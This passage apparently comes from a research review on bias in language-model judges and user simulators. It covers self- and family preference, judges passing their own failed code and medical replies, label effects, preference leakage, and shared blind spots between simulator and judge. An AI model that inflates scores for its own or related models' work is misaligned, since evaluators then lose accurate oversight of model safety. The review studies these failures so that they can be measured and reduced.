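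The same objection applies to the lifts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. Comparing judges controls for the quality of the replies, but not for how well each judge detects it. A judge that guesses gives every family about 0.5, which is more than a weak family deserves, while a discerning judge gives a strong family more than other judges do. The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four when the order of replies changed, and Qwen was the strongest family, so some of its lift may reflect better judgement. If discernment is proportional to the share of consistent verdicts, this would account for about 2.5 points of Qwen's 7.6-point lift, but only about one point of the average lift of 6.7 points. This rough estimate suggests that guessing is not the main source of the family effect. The βⱼ term in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression deals with the problem directly.

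### Familiarity, recognition and labels

The best-supported explanation for the remaining favour is familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that judges prefer text with low *perplexity*, meaning text whose next word the judge can easily predict. On their account, a judge needn't know who wrote the text. This would also explain family preference, since models trained on similar data tend to predict one another's wording.

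Awuni and colleagues measured this by computing the probability the judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each reply. The average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) was −0.69 for text from the judge's relatives and −1.38 for other text, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. They then added the difference in probability between the two replies to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, the relative's advantage shrank from about 35% to 12%.

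This does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Clear, well-organised writing may be both easier to predict and better, in which case the judge is partly rewarding quality. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the coefficients even if that variable is not the cause. Awuni and colleagues note that a direct test would vary how predictable replies are while keeping their quality the same.

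Two results from Chen and colleagues fit the familiarity account. Having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both replies in the same lively style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7% to 7.2%. When they trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, both scored about 2% or less, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the developers' own trained versions. But these models were small, so better judgement may explain part of the improvement.

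*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections that contained none of their own wording. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly.

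After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, each giving at least 81% of its ratings on two adjacent scores. Such a judge will seem to favour its own work whenever other judges rate that work poorly, which is another form of the guessing problem. The result is what one would expect if favour depends on familiar wording, though choosing story elements is very different from counselling someone like Dana. Individual judges also differed widely, which the average does not show.

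Self-recognition has weaker support as an explanation. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. But this correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the favour, since an unusual style would make text both easier to recognise and more familiar. The reversal of their summary results also casts doubt on how much the models favoured their own text. And self-recognition can't fully explain cases where a judge favours text by a related model.

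In the story experiment, each model had a characteristic pattern of choices, and a simple classifier identified the source of a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet the judges did not on average favour themselves. A recognisable pattern is therefore not enough to produce self-preference, though the experiment doesn't show whether the judges could use that pattern to recognise an author.

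Telling a judge who wrote something is a different matter. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had previously scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model. They then labelled each selection either as the judge's own or as the work of another language model, truthfully in some runs and falsely in others. The average scores were:

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
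|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the earlier unlabelled scores, six raised their scores for work they thought was theirs and lowered them for work they thought was not. The evidence that the label caused the change is strong because the same selection appeared under both labels. These judges are much newer than those in the other experiments.

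A model's name may also carry a reputation. According to Chae and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that three commercial judges gave blog posts higher scores under the label "Claude" and lower scores under "Gemini". A Claude judge would then appear to favour itself and a Gemini judge to disparage itself, even though both were responding to the names in the same way. An evaluator can leave the target's name out of the judge's instructions, but the transcript may still contain it. If Dana asks the chatbot what it is and it answers truthfully, the transcript will include the name for every later turn the judge scores.

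## Family preference survives yes/no scoring

Most experiments on favouritism used judges that compared or rated whole replies. Pombal and colleagues tested whether favouritism persists when judges answer narrow yes/no questions, which leave less room for taste. They found that it does, but it ranged from very strong in one judge to weak or absent in several others.

The study used 12 models from 2025, each as both a judge and a writer of replies: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4, three Qwen 3, GPT-5 and its open-weight relative gpt-oss-120b, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The tasks came from three collections. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each checklist item is a test that the code should pass. In both of these, code checks whether a reply meets each item, so a wrong verdict can't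 be a difference of opinion. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 yes/no items, some of them about subjective qualities such as tone. It doesn't come with correct verdicts for new replies, so the study used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference.

### The overestimation ratio

Let *O*(*j*, *g*) be the share of model *g*'s failed items that judge *j* wrongly passes. The overestimation ratio for judge *j* is

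*R*(*j*) = *O*(*j*, *j*) / (the average of *O*(*j*, *g*) over all models *g* outside *j*'s family).

A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1. For family preference, the numerator is instead the average of *O*(*j*, *g*) over the judge's relatives, excluding the judge itself.

GPT-5's own code failed 337 tests on LiveCodeBench. As a judge, GPT-5 marked 128 of those failures (38.0%) as passing. For the ten unrelated models, it marked an average of 1.9% of failures as passing, so the ratio is about 20. The table gives the same calculation for all three collections, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

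| GPT-5 as judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 7.0 |
| HealthBench | 998 of 12,054 (8.3%) | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) | 2.9 |

The IFEval result is much weaker than it looks, because its interval includes 1 and the ratio would have been about 1.05 with five wrong passes instead of seven. The paper's abstract reports that judges can be up to 50% more likely to pass their own failures. With every judge at its default settings, the only other IFEval ratio near that level is gpt-oss-120b's family ratio of 1.50 (1.00–2.16). GPT-5 is that judge's only relative, so both figures depend on the same 32 failed items.

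A ratio also grows quickly when its denominator is small. GPT-5 rarely passed other models' faulty code, which partly explains why its ratio reached 20. The effect on its total score would be modest because it failed few tests. If it had passed its own failures at the 1.9% rate, it would have given itself about 122 fewer passes in roughly 5,800 tests, a change of two percentage points.

At the other extreme, Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures on IFEval and 96% of other models' failures. The ratio of these rates was 1.03, and it could not have exceeded 1.04 even if Gemma had passed all of its own failures. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that a judge is impartial if it passes nearly everything, so an evaluator should report both rates and the difference between them along with the ratio.

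### Different judges, different tasks

GPT-5 was the extreme case. The ratios for the largest judge in each of the other families were:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
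| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

Maverick judged its own code leniently and its own medical replies harshly. Six of the 12 judges had a ratio of 1 or less on HealthBench, compared with two on LiveCodeBench and one on IFEval. A judge's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

Family preference was just as uneven. On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 judges passed failures by models in their own family more often than failures by unrelated models, and GPT-5's family ratio was 11.91 (9.89–14.29). On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio was 1.37 (1.31–1.44), while both Llama judges and both Claude judges had ratios below 1.

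Averages can hide this variation. Pombal and colleagues found no overall effect of self-judging in a regression on the HealthBench verdicts, partly because judges that favoured themselves cancelled out those that marked themselves down. The near-zero average in the story experiment by Chae and colleagues may hide a similar cancellation. An evaluator who has chosen GPT-5 can't infer from such an average that GPT-5 is fair.

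Pombal and colleagues measured favouritism in HealthBench scores by taking each judge's score for a model, subtracting the reference score, and then subtracting the judge's average error across all models. By this measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also overrated GPT-5, by 1.9 points, and Qwen 3 235B underrated it by 0.4. Awuni and colleagues recommend holding the target fixed and changing the judge. By that comparison, GPT-5 favours itself by 2.8 points relative to Claude and 5.0 relative to Qwen, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

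The abstract's figure of "up to 10 points" comes from Gemma 3 4B, which overrated itself by 10.9 points. Four unrelated judges also overrated it by 3.2 to 4.9 points, so some of the excess probably comes from replies that weaker judges tend to overrate. Five of the 12 judges underrated themselves.

Models from every judge's family vote on the HealthBench reference, so a bias shared within a family can become part of the "truth". When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference without the judge's family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 1.00 to 1.26, while the other ten judges' ratios barely changed. The original figures are therefore conservative for the GPT judges. The new reference still comes from model votes, though, so it would not reveal an error that all the models share.

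### Mistakes that are harder to see

GPT-5 wrote the best code of the 12 models and passed 94% of the tests. Its remaining mistakes are probably subtler than a weak model's, and a judge can miss a subtle mistake without favouring any model. Pombal and colleagues checked this and found that judges were less accurate on the failures of better models.

They therefore grouped the replies by the share of verdicts that all 12 judges got right, as a measure of difficulty, and recalculated the ratios within each group:

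| Verdicts the judges got right | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 13.74 (9.94–19.29) | 1.13 (0.59–1.84) | 1.86 (1.56–2.14) |
| 60–70% | 14.66 (8.94–21.48) | 1.98 (0.83–3.24) | 1.33 (1.11–1.60) |
| 70–80% | 7.36 (1.50–15.55) | 3.98 (1.48–7.33) | 2.06 (1.45–2.89) |
| 80–90% | 0.00 | 7.35 (1.34–21.10) | 2.76 (0.89–5.22) |
| All replies | 20.15 | 5.97 | 1.78 |

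If difficulty explained everything, the ratios within each group would be close to 1. GPT-5's ratios stay far above 1 in three groups, but they are all lower than its overall ratio, so difficulty explains some of the effect. The paper's claim that the ratios stay high across groups is too strong for gpt-oss-120b, whose intervals include 1 in the two hardest groups shown.

A second check used only tests that both GPT-5's code and another model's code had failed. As the judge, GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own failed code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's (3.07–12.80), and 12.33 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's (6.45–39.00). On HealthBench the corresponding ratios were 1.46 and 1.44, with both intervals well above 1. I trust these comparisons most because the judge scores both models on the same item, although one model's failure may still be more obvious than the other's.

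Some of the remaining family preference may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when it wrote the code, it may well misread the problem the same way when it judges the code, and so find nothing wrong. Similarly, a model that overlooked Dana's disclosure in turn 5 could overlook it again as the judge. Both causes give the target an undeserved pass, but an instruction to be impartial would not prevent repeated mistakes.

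### Formats, items and votes

Pombal and colleagues also compared yes/no scoring with other formats on IFEval, using only the nine open-weight judges and leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models. Pairwise comparison produced clearly more self-preference than yes/no scoring, and direct rating produced about as much. But in their version of direct rating, the judge saw the full checklist and had to report how many items the reply met, such as "2/3", so the experiment doesn't show how a checklist compares with a vague score out of 100.

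Asking about one item per call produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all the items at once. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. This small difference is no reason to abandon the compromise of scoring one turn per call on several items.

More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5's IFEval ratio was between 1.48 and 1.71 at every level of reasoning effort. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 and an accuracy of 84%. Even low reasoning effort raised its accuracy to 92%, but it also raised the ratio to 1.56 (1.15–2.08). A judge that looks fair in one configuration may not be fair in another, so the evaluator should test the judge with the exact settings that will be used for scoring.

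Some items were more vulnerable than others. In the HealthBench regression, judging its own reply raised a judge's odds of a favourable error 8% more on violation items than on credit items (interval about 1% to 16%). This is a small effect, since 8% higher odds would raise a 10% rate of missed violations to 10.7%. The subject of the item mattered more. For emergency referrals, self-judging raised the odds by a further factor of 2.2 (1.2–3.9) compared with items that had no subject label. This is worrying for conversations like Dana's, where the target may need to send the user to urgent help. The abstract also lists very short and very long items as vulnerable. The regression shows no effect of length, but its single length term could have missed a pattern in which both extremes are worse.

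Disagreement between judges can help identify items vulnerable to self-preference. On IFEval, self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues removed items on which the judges often disagreed. But removing items changes what the test measures, so it seems better to send disputed verdicts to an adjudicator. The adjudicator would still not see errors that all the judges make. On items that every model had failed, where the only correct answer was "no", the five largest judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench) because the judges wrongly passed some of the same failures.

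Those shared errors also limit how much voting helps. A majority vote of five judges, one from each family, reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18 (3.64–4.69). GPT-5 has only one vote, so at least two other judges must have passed each piece of faulty code that got through. Much of the remaining 4.18 therefore probably reflects mistakes that are hard to see. On LiveCodeBench, voting clearly lowered the ratio for four of the five judges. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the individual reductions was statistically significant.

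### From single replies to conversations

The judges in these experiments scored one reply at a time. In HealthBench a conversation can come before the reply, but the judges scored only the last turn, and the model under test had not written the earlier ones. In a simulated conversation, the target's style appears in every reply and also influences what the user writes next.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It uses eight newer models, two each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, as both doctors and judges. The doctors answered 620 clinical questions and held 200 consultations each with a patient played by Mistral Small 3.1, which belongs to none of the four families. Each judge read all eight models' answers or consultations together, with the models' names removed, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria and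 ranked them. The main measure is the average rank the other seven judges gave a model's work minus the rank the model gave its own work.

All eight judges favoured their own answers to the single questions, by an average of 1.22 places (1.18–1.26). In the consultations the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear change as the visible conversation grew from two turns to eight. This difference doesn't prove that conversation reduces self-preference, because the questions and the consultations were different tasks.

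Guessing could explain some of these results. A judge that ranks at random will place its own weak answers nearer the middle than their quality warrants, which may have happened with the Qwen models. But guessing can't explain the largest effect, because the other judges already ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers close to the middle, at about 4.7 out of eight on average, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7. Ansari and colleagues could not rule out a difference in taste, since they had not completed their blinded review by physicians and so had no outside measure of quality.

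Their judges also gave ranks and ratings rather than yes/no verdicts. Pombal and colleagues used yes/no verdicts, and two of their collections have known correct answers, but they scored only single replies. Neither study tests a per-turn checklist on a whole conversation. It is reasonable to expect some family preference there, but neither study shows how large it would be.

### What a quote check would catch

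None of Pombal and colleagues' judges had to support a verdict with a checked quote, so what follows is an inference from their results.

Favour appears on a violation item as a wrong "no", which leaves no quote to check, and on a credit item as an unearned "yes", which requires a quote. Suppose the judge credits turn 6 with asking Dana about self-harm. If it invents the question, the quote check fails. If it quotes the target's question about her job, the check passes, but an adjudicator who reads the quote will see that it is irrelevant. A vaguer item, such as "Does the target respond with empathy?", gives much less protection, because almost any sympathetic sentence would pass the program and satisfy many readers, even if an impartial judge would have refused the credit.

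Suppose that, on both kinds of item, a judge wrongly passes 30% of its relative's failures and 20% of other targets' failures, and that the quote check and an adjudicator remove half of the unearned credits for every target. The rates on credit items fall to 15% and 10%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to five. The gap on violation items stays at ten points. The overestimation ratio is 1.5 throughout, so it would not show the improvement.

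A quote requirement could therefore leave most of the remaining favour in the violation items, which usually matter most in a safety test. It could even increase the favour there, if having to find a quote makes a judge less likely to answer "yes" about a related model. The 8% difference that Pombal and colleagues found came from judges that didn't have to provide quotes, so it doesn't show whether a quote requirement has either effect.

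An experiment to test for family preference would need stored conversations with targets from at least three families and a simulator from a fourth. To produce enough failures, the evaluator could secretly instruct each target to fail in particular ways, such as discouraging the user from seeking help or ignoring a disclosure. The target has to write the bad reply itself, because a sentence inserted by another model would not have the target's style. People who don't know which model wrote the reply would then confirm each failure.

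Judges from all three families would score every conversation under four conditions: a verdict alone, a verdict with an unchecked quote, a verdict with a checked quote, and a checked quote for every answer, including the passage closest to a violation when the answer to a violation item is "no". Where possible, the checklist would pair a violation item with a credit item for the same failure, such as "Does the target discourage the user from seeking help from another person?" and "Does the target encourage the user to seek help from another person?" A neutral reply fails only the second, so the comparison should use replies that fail both.

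The test would measure how much more often a judge passes its relative's failures than unrelated judges do. If the inference is right, checking quotes will shrink this excess on credit items but not on violation items, and requiring a nearest candidate will shrink it on violation items too. If the excess shrinks equally on both kinds of item as soon as judges have to quote, the inference is wrong, and the reduction comes from the act of looking for evidence.

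The experiment would need about 300 failures in each group to distinguish a 30% error rate from a 20% one with 80% power. Detecting a change in that gap would take several times as many, though scoring the same conversations under every condition would reduce the number. GPT-5's 32 failures on IFEval were far too few for either purpose.

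## Why a related simulator and judge can hide each other's errors

### Four overlaps

In the experiments on family preference, a judge scores text from a related model. In a simulated conversation, the judge may also be related to the model playing the user, which creates a different risk. Four kinds of overlap are easy to confuse.

If the judge is related to the target, it may favor the target's replies (family preference). If the simulator is related to the target, the target may understand the simulated user's hints more easily than a real person's. This would improve its replies and so raise its scores, even if an impartial person did all the scoring.

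If the simulator and judge are related to each other but not to the model being tested, the judge scores only an unrelated model's text. It reads the simulated user's messages as context, so any bias that results is not self-preference. A judge that also rates how realistic the simulated user is can show self-preference, because it is then grading its own family's writing. Mock and colleagues left the judgment of realism to clinicians. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated six candidate simulators without knowing which was which.

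The simulator or judge may also be related to the model that drafted the checklist. That model can omit failures from the checklist, and a related simulator may not test for them either. ImpactBench gives its simulator probing instructions derived from the metrics, which makes the listed failures more likely to appear but not the unlisted ones. *ToolTurns* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in testing its checker, which corrects simulated users' messages. The first test used a detector that shared the checker's vocabulary of rules, so the paper added a blind human comparison of 120 corrected messages with the originals.

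One evaluation can contain several overlaps. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulator, judge and target to come from different families, but in its main experiment Gemini 3.1 Pro was both simulator and judge, and a version of it was also among the 17 targets. The paper's defence is that the simulator's instructions contain the persona but not the scoring criteria, and that a second judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, provides a check. Withholding the criteria keeps the simulator from tailoring its messages to them, but the simulator and first judge still have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the second judge was also one of the targets.

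### The circularity argument

The worry about a related simulator and judge rests on three premises:

1. Related models tend to share errors.
2. The simulator influences which failures the target has a chance to commit.
3. The judge determines which of those failures count.

If all three hold, the simulator may never provoke a failure that the judge would miss. People who check the judge against the simulated transcripts will then find nothing wrong.

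Suppose that a target can fail in ten ways in real conversations. The simulator elicits seven of them, and the judge cannot see two of the ten. In real conversations, the judge would therefore miss 20% of the kinds of failure. What human reviewers find in the simulated transcripts depends on where the judge's two blind spots fall:

| Judge's blind spots among the seven elicited kinds | Kinds the judge catches in the transcripts | Kinds it would catch in real conversations | Chance if the blind spots are unrelated |
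|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 7 (100%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7% |
| One | 6 of 7 (86%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 47% |
| Both | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 47% |

In the first row, both of the judge's blind spots are among the three kinds the simulator never elicits, so the judge looks perfect. In the last row, the review exposes the fault and makes the judge look slightly worse than it is.

The final column assumes that every pair of kinds is equally likely to be the judge's blind spots. Only three of the 45 possible pairs lie entirely among the kinds that never appear. Weighted by these chances, the review's average result is exactly 80%, so a single review can mislead, but reviews of many such pipelines would be right on average. If the simulator and judge share blind spots, the average may be wrong too. For example, if sharing raised the chance of the first row to 50% and left 25% for each of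 the others, the average review would put the judge at 89%.

In the first row, improving only the judge would not change its score or the target's, so a developer might conclude the work was wasted. Improving only the simulator would expose the judge's fault. A quote check would not help in either case, because a conversation that never took place has no passage to quote.

### Whether related models share errors

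The best evidence on the first premise comes from models answering questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Some of this agreement may occur only because certain wrong answers are tempting, which would also make unrelated people agree.

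On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by another 7.6. On the second, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Strong models from different companies therefore share many errors too, and a judge from another family would avoid only some of the simulator's blind spots.

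Experiments with judges point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, another kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and conventions not stated in the criteria, but the data could not separate them.

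All these comparisons give models the same task. A simulator and a judge have different tasks, so the circularity argument needs the stronger claim that a model which fails to produce a situation will also fail to recognise what goes wrong in it. This is plausible when the cause is missing knowledge. A model that has never encountered a new slang term for self-harm won't use it when playing Dana, and won't understand it when judging a conversation in which a real user writes it.

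A shared blind spot is less plausible when the cause is reluctance. A safety-trained model may avoid raising abortion while playing a user but still be able to judge a reply about it. One set of results also suggests that a model can be good at one role and poor at the other. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models imitated users and how closely their ratings of conversations matched people's. Among the 12 general-purpose models in their main results, Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest overall score for resembling users, yet its ratings were the closest to people's. Particular blind spots could still appear in both roles, and none of these studies tested for them directly.

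### Users who behave like assistants

The second premise has stronger support. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people role-play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the target throughout. The simulators wrote more, gave more details at once and were more polite than people. With GPT-4o as the user, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% for people. When something went wrong, simulators were more likely than people to try another approach and less likely to complain.

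These habits made the target's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. With four models trained specifically to imitate people or simulate users, its success rate was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions, rather than to greater realism.

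Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside a model. They had it reflect on 720 real dialogues, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average internal activations for the assistant's view from those for the user's, and called the resulting direction the *user role vector*. The more strongly the model's activations lie along this direction, the more the model appears to represent itself as the user. Most traits associated with assistants, such as accommodation and cooperation, pointed the opposite way.

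In 100 long conversations, activation along this direction declined as the turns went on. If that measure is a good guide, the simulator behaves least like a user in the later turns, where slow escalation would appear. But across 3,150 simulated tutoring sessions, activation correlated only moderately (0.43) with a model judge's rating of how closely each session resembled the human original. Most of the work also used a single small model, Qwen 3.5 9B.

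Simulators are also poor at ending a conversation when a real user would. Jeong and colleagues showed models 735 real dialogues that the user had abandoned after the eighth exchange and asked them at each exchange whether the user would give up. GPT-5.4 predicted a departure in only about a quarter of the dialogues and identified the right moment in 3.9%. A real Dana might have left after turn 6, before the target could earn its credit at turn 10.

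Correcting the bias is difficult. When Jeong and colleagues artificially strengthened the user role in a simulated pupil, the share of messages expressing doubt rose from 39% to 57%, further from the 34% among real pupils. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings. Some of its behaviour became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

The simulator does not control everything. A careless target will ignore some disclosures no matter who makes them, and a scenario written by clinicians can force a difficult moment that the simulator would have avoided. The extent to which the second premise applies therefore varies, and the evaluator can influence it.

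### When a simulated user makes the target look worse

A cooperative user does not always raise the target's score. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots based on Llama models, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then role-played each participant, using that person's profile, in parallel conversations with the same chatbots. GPT-5.4 scored the messages on scales from 1 to 10.

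The chatbots were more sycophantic with the simulated users, by 0.41 points on average. They also gave more specific replies (by 0.85 points) and took clearer positions (by 1.25). An evaluator who tested these chatbots only in simulation would have overestimated how much they flattered people.

The simulated users themselves differed much more from the participants:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
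|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Seeking a relationship with the chatbot | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal matters | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

GPT-5.4 was judging text from a related model, since GPT-4o comes from the same developer. It still rated the simulated users as much less natural, so any preference for a related model's text was too weak to hide the difference.

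When a real person became one point more sycophantic, the chatbot's next reply tended to be 0.15 points more sycophantic. With simulated users, it tended to be 0.08 points less sycophantic. So simulation raised the average level of sycophancy but also failed to reproduce the loop in which person and chatbot encourage each other, which an evaluation of slow escalation depends on. If a simulated Dana becomes more attached to the chatbot and it pulls back, the transcript will look safer than a conversation in which a real Dana's attachment draws it closer.

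Simulated users also tended to choose familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only human users raised certain politically sensitive subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK, or events after GPT-4o's training ended. Those recent events are probably the clearest example of a gap the simulator and judge could share, because a judge with the same training cut-off may lack the information to check a chatbot's claims about them. The simulated conversations were much more alike than the human ones, especially on emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o was old by the time of this study, and its instructions were simple, so newer simulators may do better.

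### What the judge fails to notice

The third premise is true almost by definition when the judge's verdicts go straight into the score. It becomes weaker when people review the transcripts or a program can check the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to showing a simulator and judge missing the same problem. Besides comparing users, they had models rate the conversations people had with the customer-service agent. On scales of three to five points, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, and their willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded. Other models showed similar patterns.

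Together with the results on behaviour, this suggests that a simulated user rarely acts annoyed at a robotic reply, and a model judge rarely detects that the reply is robotic. A fully simulated evaluation could therefore rate a service as pleasant when customers dislike it. But the pattern appeared in models from several families, so it is evidence of a weakness that language models share, not of an added risk from using a related simulator and judge. Replacing one of them with another company's model might not reduce the problem.

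### Preference leakage

No study cited here compares a related simulator and judge with an unrelated pair while holding everything else constant. The closest case is *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours a model because that model was trained on text written by a model related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the trained model the "student" and the model that wrote its training data the "data generator".

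GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small model was then trained on each set of answers. The three original models judged the trained copies in pairwise comparisons.

Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student trained on model *i*'s answers. The excess for student *i* is

[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*] / *A*, where *A* = [*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)] / 2.

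The *preference leakage score* is the average excess for the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, then *A* is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

With students based on Mistral 7B, and with GPT and Gemini models as generators and judges, the score depended on how closely each judge was related to the generator:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Average score |
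|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was nearly as strong after one intermediate generation of training as when generator and judge were the same model. Developers' names therefore don't fully show which models are related, since a model from one company may have learned from another company's outputs. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' text, but a small trained classifier identified the source 82% of the time. Removing style or formatting features from the replies roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair.

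When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, however, the score was close to zero for both of the small models that Li and colleagues trained. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes, or Gemini may be unusually partial. The score combines the partiality of both judges, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Preference leakage also differs from simulation because the student learned the generator's habits during training, whereas a target only reads the simulator's messages. Li and colleagues tested something closer to simulation by putting four of the generator's question-and-answer pairs in the small model's prompt, without training it on the rest. The score was then −2.7%, which shows no sign of leakage. A long conversation gives the target more text to imitate than four examples do, but this result is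 some evidence against the idea that a target picks up the simulator's style and that a related judge then favors it.

The risk is greater if the developer trains the target on simulated conversations. The target then learns habits from those conversations, so a judge related to the simulator is also related to the source of those habits. An evaluator who looked only at the models' names might classify that judge as independent.

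### When shared errors cancel

The main reply to the circularity argument is that many evaluations compare target chatbots with each other. Suppose two chatbots fail in 10% and 6% of real conversations, and the simulator and judge together miss a fifth of each chatbot's failures. The measured rates would be 8% and 4.8%, which are too low but in the right order. If the simulator and judge instead lowered both rates by the same number of percentage points, the gap between them would also be right.

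PRISM-X offers some support for this reply. GPT-4o both held the simulated conversations and judged the chatbots, yet it still recovered the participants' overall ranking of the four chatbots. It was much worse at predicting individual preferences, picking a given participant's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found that simulated users can rate assistants much as people do. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 when the simulators received detailed user profiles.

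Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much shared error cancels in a comparison, using survey answers rather than dialogues. Six models from four families answered 60 opinion questions as residents of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About 65% of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancels when one country is compared with another.

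Cancellation has a limit because every comparison includes the remaining errors of both groups. Let *C* be the variance of the error that two groups have in common and *R* the variance of the rest. If the remaining errors are independent, the error variance is

*C* + *R* for one group, and 2*R* for the difference between two.

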